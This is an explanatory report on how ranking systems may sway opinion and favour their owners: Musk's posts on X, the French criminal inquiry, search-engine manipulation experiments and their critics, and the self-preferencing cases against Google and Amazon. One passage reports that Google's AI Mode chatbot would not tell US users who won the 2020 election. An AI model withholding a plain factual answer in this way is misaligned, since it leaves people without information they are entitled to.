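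Musk denied the story, calling the article "bogus" and blaming a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). His post on 17 February, which appears in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, cited a review of his likes and views over six months and mentioned a bug. But six months of figures are a poor test of a boost that had begun four days earlier. Before the denial, Musk had joked about the flood of his posts with a picture of one woman, labelled as his tweets, force-feeding another, labelled as Twitter. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that data a university researcher collected through Twitter's own interface also seemed to support the story.

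If Platformer's account is right, as seems likely, Musk's staff could override the ranking within a day to please him, and did so without telling users. The motive was apparently to get him more attention, since the boost covered his jokes as well as his opinions. Boosting a politically active owner's posts also increases the reach of his political views, but this episode is not evidence that he ordered engineers to favour a party.

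### The jump in July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump at a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic compared reactions to Musk's posts with reactions to posts by other prominent political accounts between January and October that year.

They first looked for the date when Musk's numbers changed. They used the cumulative sum, a running total of how far each observation lies above or below the average. The total falls while views are below average and rises once they are above it, so the turning point marks the likely date of a change. For Musk, that date coincided with the endorsement.

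The next step was a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in everyone else's numbers from the change in Musk's, so that a general surge of interest in politics is not mistaken for special treatment. The first two columns of figures below show the percentage rises that Graham and Andrejevic report. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much more Musk's numbers grew than the others' did.

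| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

Much of the 138% was therefore part of a surge that everybody shared. The rest is still large, and the question is whether X caused it by changing the algorithm.

The difference-in-differences comparison is valid only if, without interference, Musk's numbers would have grown at the same rate as the others'. That is doubtful for this particular day, because Musk became part of the election story by endorsing Trump. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blogger's critique of the study, notes that the paper does not mention the assassination attempt. Ordinary engagement-based ranking would have magnified any extra interest in Musk that these events created. His lead over the others was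 greatest in views and smallest in likes. This pattern would be expected if X had pushed his posts to people who did not much care for them, but sudden news interest could also produce it by bringing in many casual readers.

The second half of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the Republican accounts gained views relative to the Democratic ones after mid-July, but that retweets did not differ significantly between the two groups. Pixel Envy objects that the groups differed because the Democrats were all politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's eldest son. Ten accounts are too few to support Graham's later conclusion that the platform tilted right after July.

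In 2024 he and Andrejevic were more careful. In a passage quoted by The Independent, they wrote that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift" in Musk's favour. They added that nobody could be sure without access to X's systems. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper for Iyer, also thought it hard to tell whether the change was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm". X's published code could not settle the matter because the company had not updated it since July 2023. X did not respond to a request for comment on the study before the researchers' article was published.

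### The French criminal inquiry

A criminal court might compel X to hand over its records, which academics cannot do. In January 2025 a French member of parliament and an unnamed senior official separately complained to the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office. They alleged that X was interfering in elections and other political matters, according to The Irish Times' *X slams French criminal probe over alleged algorithm manipulation* (2025). The unit began looking into the complaints that month, and on 11 July prosecutors announced an investigation into suspected tampering with an automated data-processing system and suspected fraudulent extraction of data from one. Both offences carry sentences of up to ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *X Says French Accusations of Data Tampering and Fraud are Politically Motivated*.

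X "categorically denies" the allegations. In July 2025 it called the investigation politically motivated, accused the authorities of distorting French law to restrict free speech, and complained that their choice of experts to examine the algorithm was biased. Free Malaysia Today's *X calls French foreign interference probe ‘politically motivated’* (2025) reports that X refused to give investigators its recommendation algorithm or real-time data and claimed a legal right to do so. Bloomberg Law's *X Says it Will Resist ‘Politically Motivated’ French Probe* (2025) quotes the company as saying it "remains in the dark" about exactly what it was alleged to have done.

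The last complaint had some merit, since prosecutors had released few details. The choice of offence is also unusual. Tampering with a data-processing system sounds like hacking someone else's computer, and the courts may have to decide whether a company can commit the offence against its own users by adjusting its own software.

On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from 2023 to 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, describing them as X's "de facto and de jure managers" at the time of the events, according to EWN's *French cybercrime authorities search X offices in France* (2026). By the time of the search, the inquiry had grown beyond the alleged use of biased algorithms. JURIST's *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged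 cybercrimes* (2026) also lists alleged complicity in spreading child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes and denial of crimes against humanity. A conviction on any of the added allegations would not show that X had biased its feed.

Musk did not attend in April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges were taking over (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. Under French law, being placed under formal investigation makes someone an official suspect and comes before any decision about a trial. If those summoned do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect. As far as public reports show, the judges had not ruled on the request by early December 2026.

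X's director in France, Laurent Buanec, continued to defend the platform in June, telling a Senate committee that its approach protects freedom of expression, according to Public Sénat's *Zones grises de l'information* (2026). In a book due out in September, Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). Because Musk is a suspect in an open case, her public call makes it easier for him and X to claim political bias, whatever the merits of the case.

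In October the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders and warned of foreign interference in France's 2027 presidential election. Musk has 241.5 million followers on X, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). Someone with that many followers could sway a foreign debate even if the feed ranked posts neutrally, so his posts about French politics are not evidence about how X ranks posts.

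The code that X published in August 2026 cannot settle the French case either, because the original complaints concern the feed as it worked by January 2025. The ranker's change history from that period would be more useful evidence, along with the messages in which staff requested and explained changes. If X kept such records, they could show whether anyone changed how the ranker treated political posts or Musk's account, and on whose orders.

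## Biased search results and undecided voters

The owner of a search engine could also try to influence an election by ranking pages that favour one candidate above pages that favour another. Experiments show that this can sway people who have no firm opinion, though by less than the most quoted figures suggest. The evidence that Google does this deliberately is poor.

### The same pages in a different order

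In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They use the term *search engine manipulation effect* for a shift in people's preferences caused by biased search rankings.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. The researchers used Australia's 2010 election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, to make sure that participants had no loyalties. Participants read short biographies of both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to look for more information on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results over five pages. Afterwards they answered the same questions again.

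All participants could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw a list that favoured neither. Participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, so those with a biased list mainly read pages favouring one candidate.

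In the first experiment, a quarter of the people with biased lists reported noticing something wrong. In the third experiment, Epstein and Robertson swapped the third result with the twenty-eighth, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate, and nobody reported noticing the bias. To avoid planting the idea of bias, the researchers asked only whether anything had bothered people. They accept that this question probably missed some who had noticed.

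The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth recruited 2,150 undecided, English-speaking voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, before they had voted. The rankings favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, all of whom the participants already knew well.

### What the percentages measure

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is *vote manipulation power*, or VMP. It is the proportional gain in votes for whichever candidate the ranking favoured, with the biased groups combined:

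VMP = (votes after the search − votes before) ÷ votes before

If 100 of 200 participants back the favoured candidate before searching and 137 do afterwards, VMP is 37%, but the candidate's share of the 200 has risen by 18.5 percentage points, from 50% to 68.5%. The last column of the table gives each experiment's result in percentage points, calculated from the published vote counts.

| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Gain in percentage points |
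|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, bias not hidden | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, bias partly hidden | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, bias better hidden | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The American online study is the most informative of the four on Australian politics because it is much larger. Among 700 people whose list favoured Gillard, her supporters rose from 317 to 489. Among 700 whose list favoured Abbott, his supporters rose from 384 to 472. Gillard's gain was about twice Abbott's, but she also gained 44 votes in the control group, so the pages themselves must have been somewhat more favourable to her. Allowing for that, the order of results raised support for either candidate by 18 or 19 percentage points. This is a large effect for a search that lasted five minutes on average.

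In *Watching the watchers*, the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that VMP exaggerates the effect because it adds up the gains from opposite manipulations, although a real search engine could favour only one candidate. VMP is about twice the average gain in percentage points with two candidates, and about three times that gain with three. Zweig shows that it can exceed 100%. If each candidate starts with 200 votes in each of three groups of 600 people, and the favoured candidate in each group rises to 420, VMP is 110%, though only 220 people in each group have switched to the favoured candidate. For India, Zweig prefers a figure of 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

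One of the two numbers journalists quote most is the claim that biased rankings can shift undecided voters "by 20% or more". All four experiments on the Australian election exceeded 20%, but the experiment with real voters, in India, reached 19.8% only after the researchers removed 56 people with "oppositional" responses. These 56 had abandoned the favoured candidate, while 133 had moved to that candidate, for a net gain of 77. Removing them leaves only the gains. Even if the ranking had no effect, some people would give different answers the second time, and this method would produce a positive result by ignoring those who moved away from the favoured candidate.

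The second number, 80%, applies to moderate Republicans in the American online study. Zweig, who mistakenly attributes it to the Indian study, points out that dividing a sample into enough subgroups will produce an extreme figure in one of them by chance.

### How close the election would have to be

Epstein and Robertson also estimated the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn in a two-candidate race:

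margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × VMP

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. An electorate of 1,000 would have 80 undecided voters online. If they start evenly divided, the favoured candidate goes from 40 votes to 50 and the rival from 40 to 30. Ten people have changed sides, creating a gap of 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

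When the researchers presented this formula, they described VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig rightly says that this is wrong, since only 10 of the 80, or 12.5%, were swayed. VMP is double that figure, but it is correct as a measure of the margin between the candidates, because each person who changes sides takes a vote from one and gives it to the other.

The inputs are more doubtful than the formula. If India's 10.6% replaces the 25%, the margin falls to about 0.85%, and about 0.4% of all voters change sides. Epstein and Robertson cite an estimate that Fox News shifted between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates around the 2000 US election, and call that effect small compared with theirs. On these assumptions, the two effects are about the same size. The Fox estimate also comes from real votes, whereas the Indian figure comes from what people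 said minutes after searching.

Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* adds that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates, and that the calculation assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, so 0.85% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The researchers would reply that a company could shift more votes than they did by adjusting its rankings continuously and showing them only to the people most open to influence. VMP was 9.5% before they took an Indian consultant's advice on the rankings midway through the election and 12.3% afterward, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

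### Warnings, alternating results and other topics

Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). Their three experiments used Britain's 2015 election, with David Cameron against Ed Miliband, and had 3,600 participants from 39 countries in total. Among participants who saw no warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the American online study.

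The team then tested two kinds of warning. A banner telling people that their results favoured a named candidate cut VMP to 22.1%. Adding a mark beside each result to show whom it favoured cut it to 13.8%. If opinion began evenly divided, the favoured candidate would gain about 20 points without a warning, 11 with the banner and 7 with the marks added. People who saw warnings opened more of the lower-ranked results, which probably explains part of the reduction.

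People who noticed the bias without help showed no sign of such protection. In the 2015 online study, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among those who did not. The first figure is too imprecise to establish that noticing the bias makes its effect worse. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust the order of search results so much that a lopsided list looks like proof that one candidate is better.

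Only alternating the results, with one page for Cameron followed by one for Miliband, removed the effect completely. The control groups saw this same list, so the finding shows, as expected, that a balanced order favours neither candidate. To adopt alternation as a policy, a search engine would have to decide how many sides an issue has and which pages belong to each. This is manageable with two candidates but unworkable for most other searches.

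*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the method beyond elections. The researchers recruited 1,137 Americans without strong views on one of three questions and measured the gain for whichever side the ranking favoured. The gain was 25.0% (12.6 points) on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% (14.7 points) on whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and 17.8% (9.5 points) on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The researchers did not hide the bias this time, and half of the people shown biased results on fracking noticed it, yet that topic produced the largest shift.

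These data are from March 2016. The main change to search pages since then is that search engines often answer a question directly above the links. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested a biased answer box together with biased results. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, which is not a significant difference, but people who saw the box opened fewer results.

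### An experiment that found no effect

Nearly all of this work comes from Epstein's institute, but *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent, preregistered test from Delft University of Technology. The analysis covered 364 people with mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten results, five on each side. The order was nearly balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased, with the extreme order placing all five results for one side at the top.

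People's opinions shifted by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between the three levels of bias. In a further analysis, the data were 8.6 times as likely if ranking had no influence as if it had some.

This seems to contradict Epstein and Robertson, but the main test could miss an effect of ranking because it measured how far each person's opinion moved and ignored the direction. Suppose that without bias half the participants move up a point and half move down, and that a biased list makes everyone move up a point. The average movement is one point in both cases, even though the ranking had a powerful effect. Draws and colleagues had registered a plan to use the direction too, but dropped it because half the biased lists favoured each side, so the changes could have cancelled out. They could have avoided this by counting every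 movement towards the favoured side as positive.

A rough version of that calculation, using their published averages, shows that opinions moved towards the favoured side by 0.01 points with little bias, 0.09 with moderate bias and 0.34 with extreme bias. The researchers' own unplanned comparison within the extreme condition also suggested an effect, but the result did not meet the strict threshold they had set for their main tests.

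The Delft study is more useful as evidence of how ranking works. People who opened more results on one side tended to move towards that side. But among the 77 who read equal numbers from both sides, which side had the top positions made no difference. So ranking probably changes opinions by affecting what people read, rather than by giving more weight to what they read first. In Delft, the whole balanced set fitted on one page, and participants had to spend at least two minutes on it. On Kadoodle, a reader might have had to go to the fourth or fifth page to find the other candidate's best material. A search engine that mixes both sides on its first page may therefore do little harm, whatever order the results are in.

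Epstein and Li list the Delft study among works that have "partially or fully replicated" the effect. The study's planned test found no effect, so the citation is misleading, even if the exploratory results support their claim.

### From a mock search to a real campaign

The experiments on the Australian and British elections mostly concerned politicians whom participants had little reason to care about. People who know almost nothing about Tony Abbott are easily influenced by what they read about him. In the American online study, VMP was 38.7% among people who were unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% among those who were more familiar with them. The much smaller result in India fits this pattern. Defenders of the research can answer that the effect in India was still statistically significant, and that local elections and party primaries often involve candidates whom voters have barely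 heard of.

A harder problem is whether the effect lasts. Participants voted again immediately after searching, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that laboratory effects on attitudes sometimes last only hours. They reply that a real campaign would expose people to biased results hundreds of times. Epstein has since studied repetition in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, and a follow-up, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, reports that the effects of repeated exposure to similar bias added up. This answers the complaint that a single search is too little to matter, but it does not show that a shift in September would last until November, since the combined effect of many exposures could be large and still fade within days.

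Voters in a campaign also hear from candidates' advertisements, the news and friends, all of which the mock searches excluded. Epstein and Robertson argue that biased search is unusual because nobody can counter it, whereas a candidate can answer a television advertisement with another one. This is true within search, but the other sources still compete with what Google shows. The experiment in India came closest to including this competition, because participants were living through a real campaign, and it produced by far the smallest effect.

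Kadoodle also fixed the query. In the British experiments, everyone saw results for the two candidates' names and nobody could search for anything else. Real users choose their own search terms, so someone who types "Miliband economic record" has already influenced which results appear.

### What Google shows people

Robertson later led a study of what Google showed real users and what they then chose. Northeastern University reports that the team analysed 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 people in 2020. Users' politics were only weakly and inconsistently related to how much partisan or unreliable news Google showed them, but more consistently related to which results they followed. Strong partisans on both sides engaged with much more partisan and unreliable news than appeared in their results, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically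 Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*.

This is good evidence against the idea that Google traps people in bubbles by giving left-wing and right-wing users different news. It also counts against one version of Epstein's theory, in which a company sends specially biased results to selected voters, although the study did not look for undecided voters in particular. But if Google tilted everyone's results towards one party, left-wing and right-wing users would still see similar lists, and this comparison would miss the tilt. One of the researchers, Katherine Ognyanova, said that the findings do not let platforms like Google "off the hook", according to Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*

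Auditors looking for a general tilt need a standard for fair results, and different standards lead to opposite conclusions. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used automated accounts to send about 4,360 election queries to four search engines and two language models before the 2024 European and US elections. The queries came from five EU countries and 15 US counties. In Europe, search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than polls, past elections or media attention would predict. In the United States, Google strongly favoured topics that matter more to Republican voters, while the other search engines favoured Democrats' issues.

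The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, counts news outlets instead and finds the reverse. After the 2026 midterm elections, it searched for Republican lawmakers and reported 247 results from outlets it considers left-wing and 29 from right-wing ones (Ruiz, *247-to-29 Imbalance*, 2026). The group has an interest in the answer, and the count depends on how it classifies each outlet. But both findings could be true. If Google often shows pages about immigration, and most of those pages come from left-leaning newspapers, an audit of topics will show a Republican bias and an audit of outlets a Democratic one. Neither audit measures whether the results improve a reader's opinion of either party. An article that mentions a far-right politician, for instance, may be about a scandal.

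A tilt in search results would not prove intent, even if everyone agreed it existed, because an ordinary ranker will favour one side's newspapers if they attract more links and readers. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of Google before Switzerland's 2023 elections, found that how search results presented politicians was linked to how well they did at the polls, but popular politicians presumably also attract better coverage. The audit also found that Google treated women and women candidates differently, but left open whether the software was distorting social reality or reflecting existing biases.

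### Epstein's claims about Google

Epstein's claims go much further than his experimental results. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in December 2023, he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He also predicted that, without monitoring, it could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in 2024. The upper figure is about a sixth of the votes cast that year.

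His evidence comes from software on volunteers' computers, which records the search results, suggestions and videos they see before these disappear. In 2022 the project saved 2.5 million items from 2,742 voters in ten swing states, and by late 2023 it had more than 13,000 participants across the country. Recording real users' screens is a sensible way to collect data because, as Epstein and Robertson had warned, a regulator's own screen could look neutral while selected voters saw something else.

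The records can show only what people saw. To estimate how many votes changed, Epstein has to rely on his experiments, which are uncertain. About 137 million people voted in 2016. If 80% were online and 10% of those were undecided, the 10.6% effect he measured in India would mean that about 580,000 people changed their votes, shifting the margin by 1.2 million. That assumes all of those undecided voters saw a fully one-sided ranking. Reaching 2.6 million would take many more undecided voters or a much stronger effect than he measured in a real election.

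Epstein has also made stronger claims over time about how many elections biased rankings affect. The 2015 paper noted that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%, and concluded that biased rankings "could conceivably" affect a substantial number of them. In a later article for ProMarket, Epstein wrote that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The share of close elections doesn't establish this, because even if Google backed a candidate in every close race, many of those candidates would have won anyway.

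The theory is also hard to refute as Epstein presents it. He told the senators that if he could complete his monitoring system, technology companies would almost certainly back down in 2024, and if they did not, he would have proof of election rigging. Neutral results would therefore count as a success for monitoring, not as evidence that Google had been neutral all along. In December 2026 he published an article in The Federalist crediting Google with helping Democrats create a "blue wave" in that year's midterms.

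Google denies manipulating elections. Amit Singhal, then its head of search, wrote in Politico in 2015 that the company had never re-ranked results on any topic to manipulate users' feelings, and that it made no ranking changes specific to elections or candidates. In July 2026, Google dismissed a Media Research Center report accusing it of hiding scandals about the Democratic politician Graham Platner. Pariseau (2026), in *Google Tries, Fails to Rebut MRC Special Report*, called the reply a few quick dismissals and a personal attack.

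These denials concern deliberate interference, so they don't rule out unplanned bias. On this point, Epstein is closer to his critics than his testimony suggests. He and Li guess that programmers and executives care about only a tiny fraction of searches, and that algorithms produce most shifts in opinion without human guidance.

Outsiders can sometimes catch Google treating a political question differently in different places and still be unable to find out why. In October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search, would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Journalists who connected through other countries got the correct answer, and so did those who asked Google's separate Gemini app. Google called it a technical gap, an explanation that nobody outside the company can check, as Molloy (2026) points out in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode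 Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*

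## How Google and Amazon rank their own services and products

There is much better evidence that Google has tilted its results for commercial reasons than for political ones, because the European Commission, as a competition authority, could demand Google's data and internal documents. *Self-preferencing* means ranking one's own products or services above those of rivals for reasons other than merit. Merit is hard to judge, because a company can nearly always argue that its own product deserved its place.

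### The shopping box

A comparison shopping service gathers prices for the same product from many online shops. Google launched one called Froogle in Europe in 2004, when several rivals were already established there. Froogle, which later became Google Shopping, did badly at first. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on its decision against Google, quotes an internal Google document from 2006: "Froogle simply doesn't work".

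From 2008 Google changed how it presented the service in its main search results. The Commission objected to two practices that worked together:

- **Promotion:** Google showed its own service's results in a box at or near the top of the page, with pictures and text.
- **Demotion:** Rival services appeared only as ordinary blue links, and Google's general ranking software included criteria that pushed them down. The box was exempt from that software.

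On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results. Without the demotion criteria, rivals could still have appeared just below the box. Those criteria might also have lowered Google's own service if Google had not shown it in the box, since it too consisted largely of other companies' product listings.

The Commission's evidence included data on about 1.7 billion searches, along with experiments and surveys. Of every 1,000 clicks on ordinary results, about 950 went to the first page and 350 to the top result alone. The first result on the second page got about 10. These figures overstate the effect of position, because the top result is usually also the most relevant. But when the same result moved from first place to third, it lost about half its clicks even though its relevance had not changed.

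Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom after the practice began there, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since the service started small and online shopping was growing. Rivals' losses are better evidence of the practice's effect. After the demotions, traffic to certain rival sites suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, by up to 92% in Germany and by 80% in France, and the Commission found no other explanation. The average rival may have lost less, since these figures cover only certain sites.

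In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, based on what Google's comparison shopping service had earned in the 13 countries concerned. It also ordered Google to position and display rival services using the same methods it used for its own.

### Was Google improving its results?

Google replied that the box was an improvement. Kent Walker, then its general counsel, argued in 2017 that shoppers prefer links straight to a product over links to another site where they must search again. He also said the Commission had overlooked competition from Amazon, where many people start looking for products.

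Walker's point about convenience justifies having a product box, since someone who searches for a kettle probably does want to see kettles with prices, but it doesn't answer the Commission's objection to the terms on which Google's service and its rivals could appear. In 2021, the EU's General Court likewise accepted that Google's product results and ranking algorithms might be improvements in themselves, but held that this did not justify treating rivals unequally. The court also found no proof that the practice had harmed competition between general search engines, so it annulled that part of the decision, but it upheld the full fine.

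Google appealed again. According to the law firm Hammarskiöld's *On September 10 2024 we have reached the end* (2024), Google argued, among other things, that the Commission should have examined whether the practice could drive out competitors as efficient as Google. On this view, a rival that collapses without free traffic from Google may not have been good enough to attract visitors by itself.

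The EU's highest court dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024 (*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). The court said that a dominant company does not automatically compete unfairly when it favours its own products, but that Google's conduct was unlawful because of the characteristics of the market and the circumstances of the case.

Whether Google has since complied is disputed. After the 2017 decision, it let rival comparison services bid against Google Shopping for places in the box. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade publication's account of a later EU decision, describes these auctions. A shop that wants to advertise in the box must go through a comparison service, which bids on its behalf. Nearly all the resulting ads link to the shop rather than the comparison service's own site, so rivals act mostly as buyers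 of advertising and get few visitors of their own. Their bids are also a real cost, whereas Google Shopping pays its bids to its own parent company.

In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that it had ended the abuse, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. But a Stockholm court decided, in a damages case brought by Klarna, that the abuse had never stopped. Google lost about £950 million in that case, according to PPC Land. Damages claims by rivals may therefore cost Google more than some of the regulators' fines.

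### The Digital Markets Act

The Shopping case took so long that many rivals could not benefit from the result. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, instead sets rules in advance for *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. The rule has applied to Google's search engine since 7 March 2024.

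The Commission opened an investigation that same month and sent Google its preliminary findings in March 2025. Near Media's *Thoughts on the European Commission’s Preliminary Finding of Self-preferencing by Google* quotes the Commission's preliminary view that Google was favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport, financial and sports results by putting them at the top of the page or in dedicated spaces, with richer formats and filters. Google responded that the DMA would hurt European businesses and consumers and make products worse, according to Android Central's *EU Commission finds that Google Search and Play Store fail to comply*.

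On 23 July 2026 the Commission confirmed the breach and fined Google €460 million for it, out of a total of €890 million that also covered restrictions in Google's app store (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The full decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games, but not financial results, which the preliminary findings had included.

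According to PPC Land, the Commission asked whether each service is distinct from the search engine, whether other companies offer something similar that also appears in the results, and whether Google treats its own version more favourably. "Ranking" in this test covers every kind of prominence, including pictures, the amount of information shown and what users can do without leaving the page.

Google mainly contested the first question. It argued that the law defines search results as information in any format, so a table of flights is a modern search result. The Commission agreed about the format but said that a search engine, by definition, searches in principle all websites. The flight and shopping units also let people filter and compare offers with a view to buying. The sports unit draws mostly on data that Google licenses from selected suppliers. Google's programmers wrote the solitaire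 game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire", so the game is not the result of a search.

Unlike in 2017, the Commission did not have to show harm. Google objected that there was no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users, and the Commission answered that the DMA does not require any. This makes the rule quicker to enforce, but it also makes the decision weak evidence of whether consumers were harmed. Someone who searches for solitaire, for example, may be happy to play Google's own version.

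The fine was about 0.13% of the annual worldwide turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or roughly 11 hours of revenue. If Google still does not comply, the Commission can adopt a further decision charging up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which would be about €49 million a day on the 2025 figures.

Google had 60 days to comply, until about 21 September 2026. It could remove the extra prominence from its own services or give similar services the same prominence. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Walker mentions only removal, saying that Google must strip out instant prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, to the benefit of "a small group of self-serving complainants". The consumer organisation BEUC sides with the Commission in *European Commission is right to prevent Google’s anti-steering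 and self-preferencing practices* (2026).

Walker's complaint leaves out the second option, which also has drawbacks. If Google gives every hotel site a box with a map and filters, the page becomes unusable, and if it chooses only a few, it has to rank them. Rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision but said in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance will work in practice "remains unresolved". Google had already begun testing new layouts, which the Commission called substantial progress. Google and the Commission are still discussing how the rule applies to AI Mode and to AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results.

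In July Google said it was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). In September it announced an appeal against a different order, on sharing search data and opening up Android (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)).

### Search and the default seller on Amazon

Amazon makes two ranking decisions before most purchases. The first is how to order search results. When someone searches for "phone charger", Amazon ranks the matching products using signals such as past sales and mixes in listings that sellers have paid to promote. Some of the products belong to Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics.

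The second decision is who sells the chosen product. Several sellers may offer the same charger, and Amazon itself may be one of them. Amazon picks one offer for the default-seller box, known as the Buy Box or Featured Offer, which has the buttons for adding the item to a basket or buying it immediately. Shoppers have to click further to see the other offers, and few do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through the box, so a seller that loses it can expect almost no sales of that product.

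For *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021), Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin of The Markup, a news organisation, ran 3,492 popular searches on Amazon and recorded the results. Amazon's own brands and brands sold exclusively on Amazon made up 5.8% of the products but took the top spot in 19.5% of searches. Being an Amazon brand or exclusive predicted which product came first better than star ratings or the number of reviews did, which makes popularity a less likely explanation for the gap.

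Amazon told The Markup that it does not favour its own brands in search results. It described the listings marked "featured from our brands" as merchandising placements rather than search results. A shopper would struggle to tell the difference because these listings appeared in the same grid as the other listings. However, The Markup's analysis could not account for how often people buy a product after viewing it or how often they return it. A good ranking system would use both measures, which Amazon can see but outsiders cannot.

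Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay compared similar products more directly in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023). Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them as they shopped. The economists estimated how much higher Amazon-brand products ranked than others with similar observable characteristics. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. If paying for promotion moved a charger up ten places, for example, being an Amazon brand would move it up three to six. This is a substantial benefit, since rivals pay for theirs, but the comparison cannot account for qualities that the extension did not record.

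In 2021 Reuters reported on internal documents from Amazon's business in India that described a technique called "search seeding". Staff used it to place newly launched Amazon-brand products among the first two or three search results. A new product has no sales record to justify such a position, so this looks like deliberate favouritism, at least in India. Amazon called the report's claims incorrect and unsubstantiated.

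ProPublica, another news organisation, examined the default-seller box in 2016 by following 250 frequently bought products. About three-quarters of the time, the box went to Amazon or to a seller paying for its delivery services, even when others had substantially cheaper offers. But the prices included shipping, which Amazon Prime members often do not pay. A slightly more expensive offer may also be better if it arrives much sooner. In December 2022 Amazon settled a European investigation by promising, without admitting wrongdoing, to treat all sellers equally when choosing the default offer. It also agreed to display a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery.

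### The American case against Amazon

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that Amazon fills search results with irrelevant advertisements and favours its own products over ones it knows to be better. These claims are part of a larger case alleging that Amazon illegally maintains monopolies as an online superstore and in services for sellers.

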